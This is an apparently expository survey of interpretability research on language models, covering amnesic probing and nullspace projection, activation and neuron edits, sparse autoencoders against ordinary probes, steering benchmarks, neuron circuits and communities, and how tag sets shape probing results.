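*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) removed a property from BERT's representations and measured how much worse BERT became at predicting words. Its removal method, iterative nullspace projection, comes from *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020), which used the method to remove gender from word vectors.

The method begins with an ordinary linear probe. If the property has two values, the probe has a single weight vector $w$, and the matrix

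$$P = I - \frac{w w^{\top}}{w^{\top} w}$$

subtracts from each representation its component along $w$. For example, if $h = (3, 1)$ and $w = (1, 1)$, then $w \cdot h = 4$ and $Ph = (3,1) - \tfrac{4}{2}(1,1) = (1,-1)$. Now $w \cdot Ph = 0$, as it is for every other projected vector, so the probe can no longer tell any two words apart. With more than two tags, the probe has a matrix $W$ with one row per tag, and the projection removes the components along all the rows. What remains lies in the nullspace of $W$, the set of vectors $x$ for which $Wx = 0$.

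One projection is rarely enough, because several directions can carry the same property. If a probe puts all its weight on one of two identical neurons, projecting out its direction leaves the other neuron intact. The method therefore trains a new probe on the projected vectors, removes its directions too, and continues. The complete projection is

$$P = P_{N(W_m)} \cdots P_{N(W_1)}\, P_{N(W_0)},$$

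where $P_{N(W_i)}$ projects onto the nullspace of probe $i$. Elazar and colleagues stopped when a new probe came within one point of the accuracy of always guessing the most common tag.

"Amnesic Probing" includes two controls for its removal experiment. The first removes the same number of random directions, because any large removal could reduce accuracy. The second attaches a vector for the correct tag to each edited representation and retrains the output layer. If accuracy recovers, the missing tag is enough to explain the loss.

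The table gives their results for the final layer of the 12-layer BERT, with accuracies in per cent. The input included the word BERT had to predict, and before anything was removed, BERT was right 94% of the time.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe | Most common tag | Words, property removed | Words, random removal | Words, tag returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency relation | 738 | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
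| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

The clearest evidence that BERT uses a property is for the 12 coarse parts of speech. Removing them lowered BERT's prediction accuracy by 32 points, compared with about 4 for removing random directions, and returning the tags restored it. A probe could detect phrase boundaries far better than by guessing, but removing them made BERT's predictions very slightly better. Across the six properties, the probe's accuracy had almost no correlation with how much BERT's accuracy fell after removal.

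The evidence that dependency relations matter for word prediction is weaker than Elazar and colleagues suggest. Removing these relations took out 738 of 768 dimensions, and removing random directions lowered accuracy nearly as much. Returning the tags brought accuracy back to only 73.8%, so the projection must have removed much more than dependency relations.

BERT is mostly trained to predict hidden words, so Elazar and colleagues repeated the test with hidden words. BERT's accuracy fell from 57% to 33% when they removed coarse part-of-speech information, and to 55% when they removed the same number of random directions. Most of the loss was in function words. Accuracy fell from 82% to 17% on determiners and from 78% to 4% on conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. In some sentences, BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final". The larger loss on function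 words makes sense, because knowing that a missing word is a conjunction leaves few candidates, while knowing that it is a noun leaves thousands.

Removing a property can also point to different layers than probing does. Tenney and colleagues had found part-of-speech information in BERT's early layers, and when the words were visible, probes could predict the coarse tags with over 80% accuracy at every layer. But removing the tags reduced performance most at layer 11, by 41 points. When the words were hidden, removal had some of its largest effects around layer 3, although probes could predict the tags accurately only towards the last layers.

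### What the projection leaves behind and what else it removes

Nullspace projection removes only what a linear probe can find. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of it on word vectors, which reduced a linear classifier's accuracy on gender from 100% to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still reached 85%. BERT's later layers are nonlinear too. When Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. If a model still predicts well after a removal in an early layer, it may have used what was left.

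The opposite problem is that repeated projection removes too much. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) proposes mean projection, which removes the direction between the averages of two classes in a single step. When applied to gender in word vectors, it blocked linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of nullspace projection did, and it changed fewer of the other words' nearest neighbours.

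*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) tests whether the choice of removal method affects the results of amnesic probing. LEACE is another one-step method, designed to block all linear classifiers while changing the vectors as little as possible. In two of three cases, removing random directions hurt the model more than removing the property with nullspace projection, the original method, so those tests gave no evidence that the model used the property. This never happened with mean projection or LEACE, and returning the correct tags also restored performance better after these methods. Amnesic probing can therefore fail to show that a model uses a property because the removal was imprecise.

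### Moving activations along a probe's gradient

Two years before amnesic probing, *Under the Hood* (Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, 2018) used probes to improve a language model's grammar. The model, an LSTM with two layers of 650 units, had to prefer the right verb form in sentences such as "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests". The probes showed that the problem often began at the subject, before any nouns between the subject and the verb could mislead the model. In sentences where the LSTM chose the wrong verb, its activations at the subject already indicated singular or plural less reliably.

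Giulianelli and colleagues therefore stopped the LSTM just after the subject, measured the error of a probe for the verb's number, and moved the activations a small step in the direction that reduced the error. For a logistic probe that gives the plural a probability $p$, the step is

$$h' = h - \eta \nabla_h \mathcal{L} = h + \eta\,(y - p)\,w,$$

where $y$ is 1 if the correct verb is plural and 0 if it is singular. They set $\eta$ to 0.5. If the correct verb is plural and the probe gives this a probability of 0.3, for example, the edit adds $0.35w$. The LSTM then read the rest of the sentence as usual.

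The share of correct verbs rose from 78.1% to 85.4%. On sentences with the same grammar but randomly substituted words, it rose from 70.7% to 75.6%. In the example above, the LSTM scored "suggest" slightly higher than "suggests" before the edit and "suggests" clearly higher afterwards, while its scores for the words in between hardly changed. Giulianelli and colleagues concluded that their probes had found features the LSTM uses.

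Belinkov contrasts the conclusion that a probe can find information the model uses with Elazar and colleagues' conclusion that the model does not always use what a probe finds. The two are compatible, and Elazar and colleagues also found that BERT uses part-of-speech information.

The choice of property and position explains much of the remaining difference. An LSTM must carry the subject's number forward to get the verb right, so an edit at the subject changes that information before the model uses it. Elazar and colleagues removed phrase boundaries after the last layer, when BERT may no longer have been using them. Their results for earlier layers support this, since removing phrase boundaries did the most damage around layers 5 to 7 when words were masked.

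The gradient step uses the correct answer, so the improvement shows that the LSTM responds to the probe's direction, but not that it depends on this direction alone. Removal instead tests whether the model needs the information. If a model holds two copies of a noun's number, shifting one copy could change the predicted verb, while deleting that copy might change nothing.

### Changing the tense of a translation

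Editing a single neuron can change a model's output. Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, studied LSTMs that translated United Nations documents from English. The neurons they examined were dimensions of the hidden state in the top layer of the encoder, the part that reads the English sentence. One neuron in an English-to-Arabic model was positive on present-tense verbs such as "recalls" and negative on past-tense verbs such as "published". It responded correctly to the irregular past-tense verb "held", but it also responded weakly to plural nouns such as "videos", perhaps because they end like "recalls".

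To change a word's tense, Bau and colleagues replaced the neuron's activation with

$$\alpha = \mu_1 + \beta(\mu_1 - \mu_2),$$

where $\mu_1$ is its average for the current tense and $\mu_2$ its average for the desired one. Setting $\beta = -1$ gives exactly $\mu_2$, and more negative values go further. They counted an edit as a success if the corresponding word in the translation had the desired tense.

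In an English-to-Spanish model, changing the one neuron that best predicted tense turned past into present 67% of the time and present into past 49%. Many of the failures had no tensed verb in the relevant place. The setting that worked best for changing past to present lowered BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, by about 2 points. Other properties were harder to change. Even with five neurons, the success rate was 37% for number and 21% for gender, and editing more neurons did not help. Bau and colleagues suspect that these properties are spread across more neurons than tense is.

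### Which ranking finds the neurons a model uses

Antverg and Belinkov applied a similar test to neuron rankings. The second pitfall they describe is judging a ranking only by the information its top neurons encode, without checking whether the model uses those neurons. They first set the top neurons in multilingual BERT to zero. In most configurations, they could zero about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, without changing the output.

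Their second edit pushes the neurons towards another value of the property. With $q(z)$ again standing for the average representation of words with value $z$, the edit for a selected set of neurons $S$ is

$$h'_S = h_S + \alpha_S \big(q(z')_S - q(z)_S\big),$$

where each neuron's difference is multiplied by its own coefficient in $\alpha_S$. The coefficients run from 8 for the top-ranked neuron down to 0 for the lowest. Antverg and Belinkov then measured how often the predicted word kept its dictionary form but changed its value. When they edited tense, "makes" becoming "made" counted as a success, but "makes" becoming "prepared" did not.

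The table gives the success rate for each of the three rankings at the point where editing more neurons stopped helping, with the number of neurons edited in brackets.

| Property | Layer | Linear | Gaussian | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 2 | 39% (60) | 26% (150) | 38% (30) |
| | 7 | 37% (50) | 34% (70) | 34% (30) |
| | 12 | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| Spanish number | 2 | 28% (110) | 19% (100) | 35% (60) |
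| | 7 | 26% (50) | 20% (40) | 25% (30) |
| | 12 | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
| Spanish gender | 2 | 29% (50) | 25% (80) | 37% (50) |
| | 7 | 29% (50) | 31% (50) | 33% (30) |
| | 12 | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |

Probeless had the highest success rate in five of these nine cases and never needed more neurons than the others. The Gaussian ranking, which was best for probing with small sets of neurons, did worst in most cases. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that Probeless more often selects neurons that the model uses, though its edits caused more unrelated errors.

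However, the test favours Probeless. Probeless ranks neurons by the difference between their averages, and the edit moves each neuron in proportion to that same difference. The neurons it ranks highest therefore change the most, which may explain some of its advantage. The Gaussian ranking has a further disadvantage because it tends to skip duplicate neurons, and an unedited duplicate can preserve the old value.

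Yin, Gu and Shen (2025), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, found a larger gap between activity and use when they looked for neurons specific to one programming language in Llama-3.1-8B. One method, LAPE, selects neurons by how unevenly they activate across languages. Setting its 2,752 Python neurons to zero lowered the share of Python problems the model solved only from 46% to 43%, while its JavaScript score fell from 41% to 26%. Their own score for a neuron with activation $a$ also uses the gradient of the model's loss:

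$$\mathrm{PLS} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,|a| \cdot \left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a}\right|\,\right].$$

Zeroing the 4,656 Python neurons chosen by this score reduced the Python result to 8%, compared with 38% when the same number of random neurons were zeroed. Part of this difference is expected, because $a$ times the gradient approximates how much the loss changes when a neuron is set to zero, so the score selects neurons for roughly the effect that the ablation measures. The chosen neurons were not always specific to one language, since zeroing the Python set also cut the JavaScript result to 9%.

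### When the probe changes and the output does not

An edit can change a probe's output as intended without having much effect on what the model writes. Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, tested this with the Big Five personality traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness. They gave Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model, the 60 statements of a standard personality questionnaire and asked it to name the trait each one measures. For each trait, they looked for MLP neurons that were more active on that trait's statements than on the rest.

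In one experiment, researchers edited neurons to make the model treat a statement about one trait as if it concerned another. They raised the target trait's neurons to the 99th percentile of their activations on that trait's statements, and lowered the original trait's neurons to the 1st percentile of their activations on other statements. At layer 16, they edited the top 30% of MLP neurons for each trait. For some traits, a probe on that layer then predicted the target trait in over 80% of cases, with few changes to any third trait.

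When Harada and Hamada restricted the same kind of edit to layer 16, it had almost no effect on which trait the model named. They had to edit the top 30% of neurons across the whole model to get substantial changes, and even then the success rate reached only about 50% for extraversion, the most responsive trait. When they tried to make the model name agreeableness or negative emotionality, it often named extraversion instead.

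The edit can change the probe's prediction more easily than the model's answer, because the edited neurons contribute directly to the representation the probe reads. The model produces its answer 16 layers later, and the layers in between may not respond to the change or may use other evidence from the statement. The experiment is small, and because its output is a single label, it tests whether the model recognises a trait, not whether it behaves accordingly. But it does show that measuring a change in a probe's prediction can't replace measuring the model's output.

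### Activations outside their normal range

A common objection to all these edits is that they can put a model into a state it never reaches on real text. For example, if a neuron's activation averages 5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, setting it to zero moves it ten standard deviations from its average. The output may then change because later layers receive an input unlike any in training, even if they never used the information in question. When Antverg and Belinkov zeroed 600 to 700 neurons, multilingual BERT mostly predicted meaningless punctuation.

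Other edits have the same problem. The hidden activations of a standard LSTM always lie between −1 and 1, but in one example Bau and colleagues had to set a tense neuron to −20 to change a French translation from past to present, and to −50 for a Chinese one, though 0 was enough for Spanish. Large values could also ruin the translation. When they edited a number neuron to make "The interested parties" singular, moderate values gave "La parte interesada", but higher ones gave "Gran útil" ("great useful"), which is singular but nonsense. Antverg and Belinkov moved a neuron by as much as eight times the difference between its averages, and found that smaller coefficients changed fewer words in the intended way.

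*Shielded Representations* (2023) points out that each round of nullspace projection shortens the vectors, and that their length approaches zero as the rounds continue. Removing the same number of random directions controls for this only in part, because it may not shorten the vectors by the same amount.

Harada and Hamada avoided extreme values by choosing each neuron's new activation from its observed range. But setting thousands of neurons to their 99th percentile at once may still create a combination that no real text produces. Giulianelli and colleagues edited activations in small steps, which is safer, and checked that the edits left the LSTM's predictions on ordinary text nearly unchanged.

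The objection applies mainly to edits that lower the model's performance. Ravichander and colleagues argue that if a model performs as well after a property is removed, it did not need the property, but that a drop in performance is ambiguous. This assumes the removal was complete, which nullspace projection cannot guarantee.

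## Single neurons compared with learned features

Ranking and editing neurons makes sense only if a neuron is a reasonable unit to study. One reason to doubt this is superposition, which would make neurons respond to several features. A more practical reason is that researchers usually work out what a neuron responds to by reading the sentences that activate it most, and the answer can change with the collection of text they use.

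### A neuron with three meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran BERT on four collections of sentences. Their neurons are dimensions of the final-layer hidden state for the marker at the start of the input. The Quora questions that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from a set of Wikipedia passages described historical events and began with a date. Those from novels were about people taking things out of pockets and bags, as in "Pilcher took a walkie-talkie out of his coat". Anyone who had looked at only one collection would have confidently given the neuron the wrong label.

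To see how common this was, pairs of annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction, or a random sample. The annotators did not know whether a set was a random sample. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions and 14% of the random samples. A neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

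Bolukbasi and colleagues give three explanations for why the same direction in BERT's representation space can seem to encode different concepts in different text collections. The collections occupy different regions of the space, so the sentences furthest along a direction come from a different region in each collection. Within a region, similar sentences lie close together, so the top sentences for almost any direction tend to resemble one another. Annotators also see patterns that aren't there, and some reported nearly three times as many patterns per direction as others.

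Some directions had a stable meaning. For 1.9% of neuron-word pairs, the word became steadily more frequent or steadily less frequent in all four collections as the neuron's activation rose. By chance, this would happen for 1.7% of pairs in a single collection and for far fewer in all four.

The illusion is evidence against naming any unit, including a unit of a sparse autoencoder, from its top examples in one dataset. It is weaker evidence against neurons in particular, because random directions produced it just as often.

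### Sparse autoencoders as probes without labels

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its own directions instead of using the model's coordinates. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, write it as

$$z = \sigma(h W_{\mathrm{enc}} + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = z W_{\mathrm{dec}} + b_{\mathrm{dec}},$$

where $\hat{h}$ is the rebuilt representation. Each entry of $z$ starts as the same kind of score that a linear probe computes, so they describe an SAE as a set of linear probes whose labels are unknown. In Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, $\sigma$ sets an entry to zero unless it reaches a learned threshold. The largest of these SAEs have about a million units.

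SAEs are attractive because they might find concepts that nobody thought to label. There is also some evidence that SAE units are closer than neurons to having a single meaning. Jørgensen and Hansen cite Fereidouni and colleagues (2025), who measured this.

However, nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to check the units against. Researchers had mostly judged SAEs by how accurately they reconstruct activations, which does not show that the units match concepts. In 2025, two groups tested SAEs on practical tasks instead.

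### Sparse autoencoders against ordinary probes

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, reasoned that if SAE units match concepts, a probe built on a few of them should work better when labels are scarce or poor. They assembled 113 yes-or-no datasets, one of which asked whether a headline appeared on the front page, and took the last token's representation from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. Their SAE probes used the 16 or 128 units whose averages differed most between the two classes, the same measure Probeless uses. The baselines were logistic regression with and without first reducing the dimensions, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

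Picking the best of many SAE probes by test score would have overstated their performance, so Kantamneni and colleagues picked the method with the best validation AUC for each dataset and then recorded its test AUC. They did this once with SAE probes among the options and once without. With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, an SAE probe had the best validation AUC on 14 of the 113 datasets, and including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test AUC. Adding them gave no meaningful gain with fewer examples, down to two, or with classes as unequal as 5% and 95%. When the researchers randomly flipped some of the training labels, logistic regression did better on average than an SAE probe.

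SAE probes also often generalized worse when the text changed. One unit detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the sentences were translated into French. The unit did not activate on the French phrase, so its label should have been "the English words 'living room'".

Bricken and colleagues (2024) had earlier found a slight advantage for SAE probes, using a single dataset and taking each unit's highest activation anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues also used the highest activation, the share of datasets on which SAE probes beat the baselines rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when the baselines included a probe that learns which tokens to weight most.

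The units did help to find errors in datasets. One unit that responded to ungrammatical sentences was active on many sentences that CoLA labels acceptable, and most of those were ungrammatical. In a sample of 1,000 CoLA sentences, the majority answer from three language models differed from the label in 25% of cases. But logistic regression also picked out ungrammatical sentences labelled acceptable. Kantamneni and colleagues present their results as one piece of evidence about SAEs rather than a judgement of the whole approach, since even a perfect set of concepts might help probes only a little.

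### Detecting a concept and steering towards it

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared methods for detecting a concept in text and for steering a model to write about it. For each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B, they took 500 concepts from existing descriptions of SAE units. A language model wrote texts containing each concept. Each concept had 144 training examples, half of them without the concept, and the detection test included texts that used a related word in another sense.

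The simplest supervised method takes the average representation of texts with the concept, $\mu_+$, and of texts without it, $\mu_-$. Their difference gives a direction for both jobs:

$$w = \mu_+ - \mu_-, \qquad \text{detection score} = w \cdot h, \qquad h' = h + \alpha w.$$

Wu and colleagues rescaled $w$ to length 1 and chose the steering strength $\alpha$ separately for each concept. A language model then gave the output three ratings from 0 to 2, for presence of the concept, relevance to the user's instruction and fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so it is zero if any of them is zero. The table gives averages over the four layers.

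| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both jobs | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE unit with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE unit chosen with the training labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
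| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

Supervised probes clearly beat SAEs at detection, though the test can't have been very demanding, since counting words scored 0.914. The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than the SAE units. This is another case in which a direction that predicts a concept has little effect on the output.

The two SAE rows come from the same autoencoders. Choosing units with labelled examples instead of by their descriptions raised the AUC from 0.695 to 0.917, which means that poor descriptions caused much of the failure at detection. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic descriptions were partly responsible. Kantamneni and colleagues found a unit that detected places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989 but was described as "names of researchers and scientific authors". However, choosing units that were better at detection did not improve steering.

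Jørgensen and Hansen got better steering by using human labels. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each SAE unit, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active and used this to predict the post's tags. They dropped rare tags, as well as units with little effect on the output, and kept the 50 best unit-tag matches. On several forums, steering Gemma-2-9B with these units scored close to AxBench's LoRA result but below prompting.

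Labels account for only part of this improvement. Some of it comes from picking good units, since the selected units steered better than random ones even with their old automatic descriptions. AxBench sampled its concepts at random, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen looked for the best matches, so their result is stronger evidence about well-chosen SAE units than about typical ones.

### Features built from neurons

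Learned features can also be groups of existing neurons. If $a_i$ is the activation of MLP neuron $i$ and $v_i$ is its column in the second weight matrix, the MLP's output, leaving out constants, is

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = \sum_i a_i v_i.$$

In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) put the activations for many tokens into a matrix $A$, with one column per token, and approximated it as the product of two matrices, $A \approx ZY$. Each column of $Z$ is a feature, a weighted group of neurons that tend to be active together. The entries of $Y$ cannot be negative and give the amount of each feature in each token. To keep the groups small, they set all but the largest weights in each column of $Z$ to zero.

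With 100 such features per layer, steering Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B towards concepts worked better than with public SAEs in every layer tested. The features also often matched or beat differences of averages. Language models scored the outputs, though their scores agreed well with human ratings on a sample of 50.

The groups may also explain why single neurons look polysemantic. A neuron that belongs to several groups would seem to have several meanings, even though each group could still have a specific one. In GPT-2, the features for the seven days of the week shared a core of neurons, and each day also had some of its own. Amplifying the core in GPT-2 Large raised the scores of all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying Sunday's own neurons raised "Sunday" by 2.6 and lowered the other six. The separation was not perfect, since amplifying Thursday's neurons also slightly raised "Wednesday".

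### Circuits of about 200 neurons

If models compute with small groups of neurons, it should be possible to find a small group, called a circuit, that produces a particular behaviour. Arora and colleagues looked for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B that choose between singular and plural verbs, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". For each of four sentence patterns, they used 300 pairs of sentences to find the circuit and 40 to test it. The sentences in each pair differed in whether a noun was singular or plural.

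To test a circuit $C$, they set every unit outside it to its average activation over the dataset. They then measured $m(C)$, the model's score for the correct verb form minus its score for the other. Let $m(M)$ be the same difference for the intact model $M$, $m(\varnothing)$ the difference with every unit at its average, and $m(\bar{C})$ the difference with only the circuit's units at their averages. Then

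$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\bar{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. For example, suppose the correct verb scores 5 points higher than the incorrect one in the intact model and 1 point higher in the fully averaged model. A circuit that keeps the difference at 4.8 has a faithfulness of (4.8 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.95. If averaging out the circuit lowers the difference to 1.2, its completeness is (1.2 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.05. Both measures are necessary because a circuit that contains only one of two copies of the subject's grammatical number could be perfectly faithful, yet removing it might change nothing.

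The choice of activation explains the hundredfold difference in circuit size between the MLP's output and the activations before its second matrix. A neuron's contribution to the output is $a_i v_i$, and $v_i$ generally has non-zero entries in all 4,096 output coordinates. Keeping that contribution requires only one activation but may require thousands of output coordinates. The scores that Arora and colleagues used to select units fit this explanation, since a few MLP activations scored far higher than the rest and together added up to most of the effect.

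The result also depended on the scoring method. The usual method, integrated gradients, moves a unit's activation in steps from its value in one sentence of a pair to its value in the other and adds up the estimated effects. With this method, circuits of neurons were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE units. Arora and colleagues then used RelP, which treats the model as linear around one input by holding quantities such as the attention weights fixed. RelP scores a unit by multiplying the difference in its activation between the two sentences by the gradient of $m$ in this simplified model.

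With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and SAE units no longer had an advantage over neurons. The model has 458,752 MLP neurons, and Arora and colleagues count a neuron separately at each position in the sentence. Activations also outperformed outputs in two Gemma 2 models.

This undermines the argument that neurons are too entangled for tracing circuits, at least on simple sentences, but it does not show that each neuron has one meaning. One neuron in the circuit was negative on plural subjects in English, while its positive activations were mostly on what seem to be Spanish and Portuguese forms of "to be able to". Some neurons do have a clear role in other tasks. On questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", rescaling one neuron in layer 23 changed the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases.

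### Groups found first and named afterwards

Arora and colleagues chose the behaviour in advance and then looked for its neurons. Shilov, Fel and colleagues, in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, later reversed the order. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on about ten million prompts from web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts, and scored each MLP neuron at the last token by

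$$\left|\,a \cdot \frac{\partial \log p(\hat{y})}{\partial a}\right|,$$

where $a$ is its activation and $\hat{y}$ the word the model thinks most likely to come next. Like the score Yin and colleagues used for programming languages, this estimates the effect of setting the neuron to zero.

Shilov and colleagues kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer for each prompt and linked neurons that appeared together more often than their individual frequencies would predict. Two unrelated neurons that each appear on 1% of ten million prompts would appear together about 1,000 times by chance, so only a much higher count is informative. They then used an algorithm to divide the network into communities of densely linked neurons at six levels of detail, and kept communities of up to 128 neurons.

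A community then had to pass three tests on new prompts. The tests measure the KL divergence between the model's original predictions for the next word and its predictions after an edit. They can cover all of the community's layers or only some of them:

- Setting the community to zero must change the predictions substantially (a divergence of at least 0.7).
- Setting nearly all the MLP neurons in those layers to zero must also change them by at least 0.7, which shows that the layers matter for this prompt.
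- Setting the same neurons to zero but keeping the community must leave the predictions almost unchanged (at most 0.2).

The second and third tests leave unchanged 17 neurons that score highly on more than a fifth of all prompts. The rest of the model, including attention, runs normally throughout.

One community of six neurons makes the model predict a word that begins with a vowel after "an". The neurons are spread over six layers that contain 86,016 MLP neurons in total. On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. After "Diagnostic services play an", for example, the top prediction changed from "essential" to "crucial". Keeping only these six, plus four of the neurons that are nearly always important, gave a median divergence of 0.053.

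Removing any one of the six neurons made almost no difference, even the one in layer 14 that restored most of the behaviour when it alone was kept. A researcher who tested them one at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered. Other communities have less redundancy. In one that copies words from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the average divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

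Communities explained the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, at least four layers on 8.7%, and at least twelve on 3.3%. Some of this coverage is due to chance, because communities with their neurons shuffled within each layer still covered about 3%. The method found no explanation of this kind for nearly 90% of prompts, even for a single layer. It may have missed some because it uses only the last token and puts each neuron in just one community at each level of detail.

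The gradient in the score was essential. In a smaller comparison, neurons chosen by activation alone covered no more prompts than the shuffled communities did. Evidently, the most active neurons are often not the ones that affect the prediction, which is a further problem for studies that rank neurons by activation.

The language model gpt-5.6-terra labeled the communities only after the tests. For each of the 5,281 communities, it read up to 100 prompts, along with the predictions before and after removal, and assigned a category. It classified 42.3% of the communities as common phrases, such as "each other", and only 2.9% as grammar, but the grammar communities accounted for 15.3% of the prompts that the classified communities explained.

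Human categories partly shaped the search. Shilov and colleagues added about half a million prompts chosen for behaviours they expected to find, such as grammar in other languages and computer code, and they wrote the list of categories by hand. They warn that the labels may be inaccurate or too broad, but a wrong label would not affect the 10.3% because the three tests do not use labels.

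## Comparing tag sets and labelling clusters by hand

A probe is trained on labels, so a probing experiment needs them at the start, unlike Shilov and colleagues' search for communities. Using a different tag set can therefore change the result for the same model and text.

### Three inventories of semantic roles

In *A Matter of Framing*, Kuznetsov and Gurevych measured this effect for semantic roles, which record who did what to whom. John has the same role in "John gave Mary a book" and "Mary was given a book by John", but is the subject of only the first. Linguists disagree about how finely to divide these roles. PropBank numbers them, and for every verb Arg0 is roughly the doer and Arg1 roughly the thing affected. VerbNet groups verbs by their grammatical behaviour and has about 30 named roles, such as Agent and Instrument, which different verbs share. FrameNet groups verbs by the situation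 they describe and gives each situation its own roles, such as Buyer, Seller and Money.

Kuznetsov and Gurevych used English text that has all three annotations, with about 23,900 labelled roles. They trained a linear probe for each inventory on multilingual BERT. Each probe learned two mixes of BERT's layers, one for the verb and one for the word that fills the role. For comparison, they trained probes for simpler properties, such as a word's identity or its dependency relation.

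| Inventory | Role labels | Accuracy | Layers the probe used for the verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| PropBank | 5 | 96% | The same as for dependency relations |
| VerbNet | 23 | 94% | Those for word identity, extending into the syntactic layers |
| FrameNet | 189 | 92% | Those for word identity |

For the word that fills the role, all three probes used much the same layers as the probe for dependency relations. Only the mix of layers used for the verb depended on the inventory, because of how the labels are defined. A probe can choose between Arg0 and Arg1 mostly from the grammatical relation between the two words, but choosing Buyer also requires the information that the verb is about buying, and the lower layers identify the verb most directly. A researcher who had used only PropBank would have concluded that semantic roles belong with syntax, as Tenney and colleagues had.

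Tag sets with the same name can have different effects. On German text, the PropBank probe used the verb's vector much as the VerbNet and FrameNet probes did. The German PropBank labels came from a corpus with FrameNet annotation, and their role numbers are consistent within a FrameNet situation rather than across all verbs. This comparison is less reliable than the English one, because the German data had only about 5,500 labelled roles and the PropBank probe was right only 71% of the time.

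### Two ways to draw a dependency tree

Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, compared two schemes for dependency trees. Universal Dependencies (UD) links content words directly. In "A dog has chased a cat from the room", UD makes "chased" the root and links it to "room". Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD) gives function words a larger role, making "has" the root and linking "chased" to "room" only through "from".

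Kulmizev and colleagues combined Hewitt and Manning's two structural probes, for distance and for depth, to recover trees in which every link has a direction. They trained the probes on treebanks for 13 languages, using multilingual BERT and a separate ELMo for each language, and scored them by the share of words attached to the correct head. With a mix of all BERT's layers, the probes scored about 4 points higher on UD than on SUD. In Italian and Japanese, the difference exceeded 10 points in some layers. For Basque, the probes scored higher on SUD, at least in BERT's first and last layers. Kulmizev and colleagues describe Turkish and Finnish as favouring SUD in one place and as having no clear preference in another.

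The shape of the trees accounts for much of this. SUD routes links through function words, which makes its trees taller. The longest path from the root averages 5.9 links in SUD and 4.2 in UD. From UD to SUD, the height rises from 4.4 to 8.2 in Japanese but only from 3.0 to 3.4 in Turkish, which mostly uses word endings instead of function words. Across languages, the increase in height had a correlation of 0.82 with UD's advantage.

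Kulmizev and colleagues describe the result as the models' preference for UD, but it could also come from the probe. When they fine-tuned BERT as an ordinary parser, it attached 89.9% of words correctly in UD and 89.6% in SUD, a difference that was not statistically significant. Diego-Simón and colleagues found that structural probes in particular have trouble with deep trees, so a scheme with deeper trees could score lower even if the model encoded both schemes equally well.

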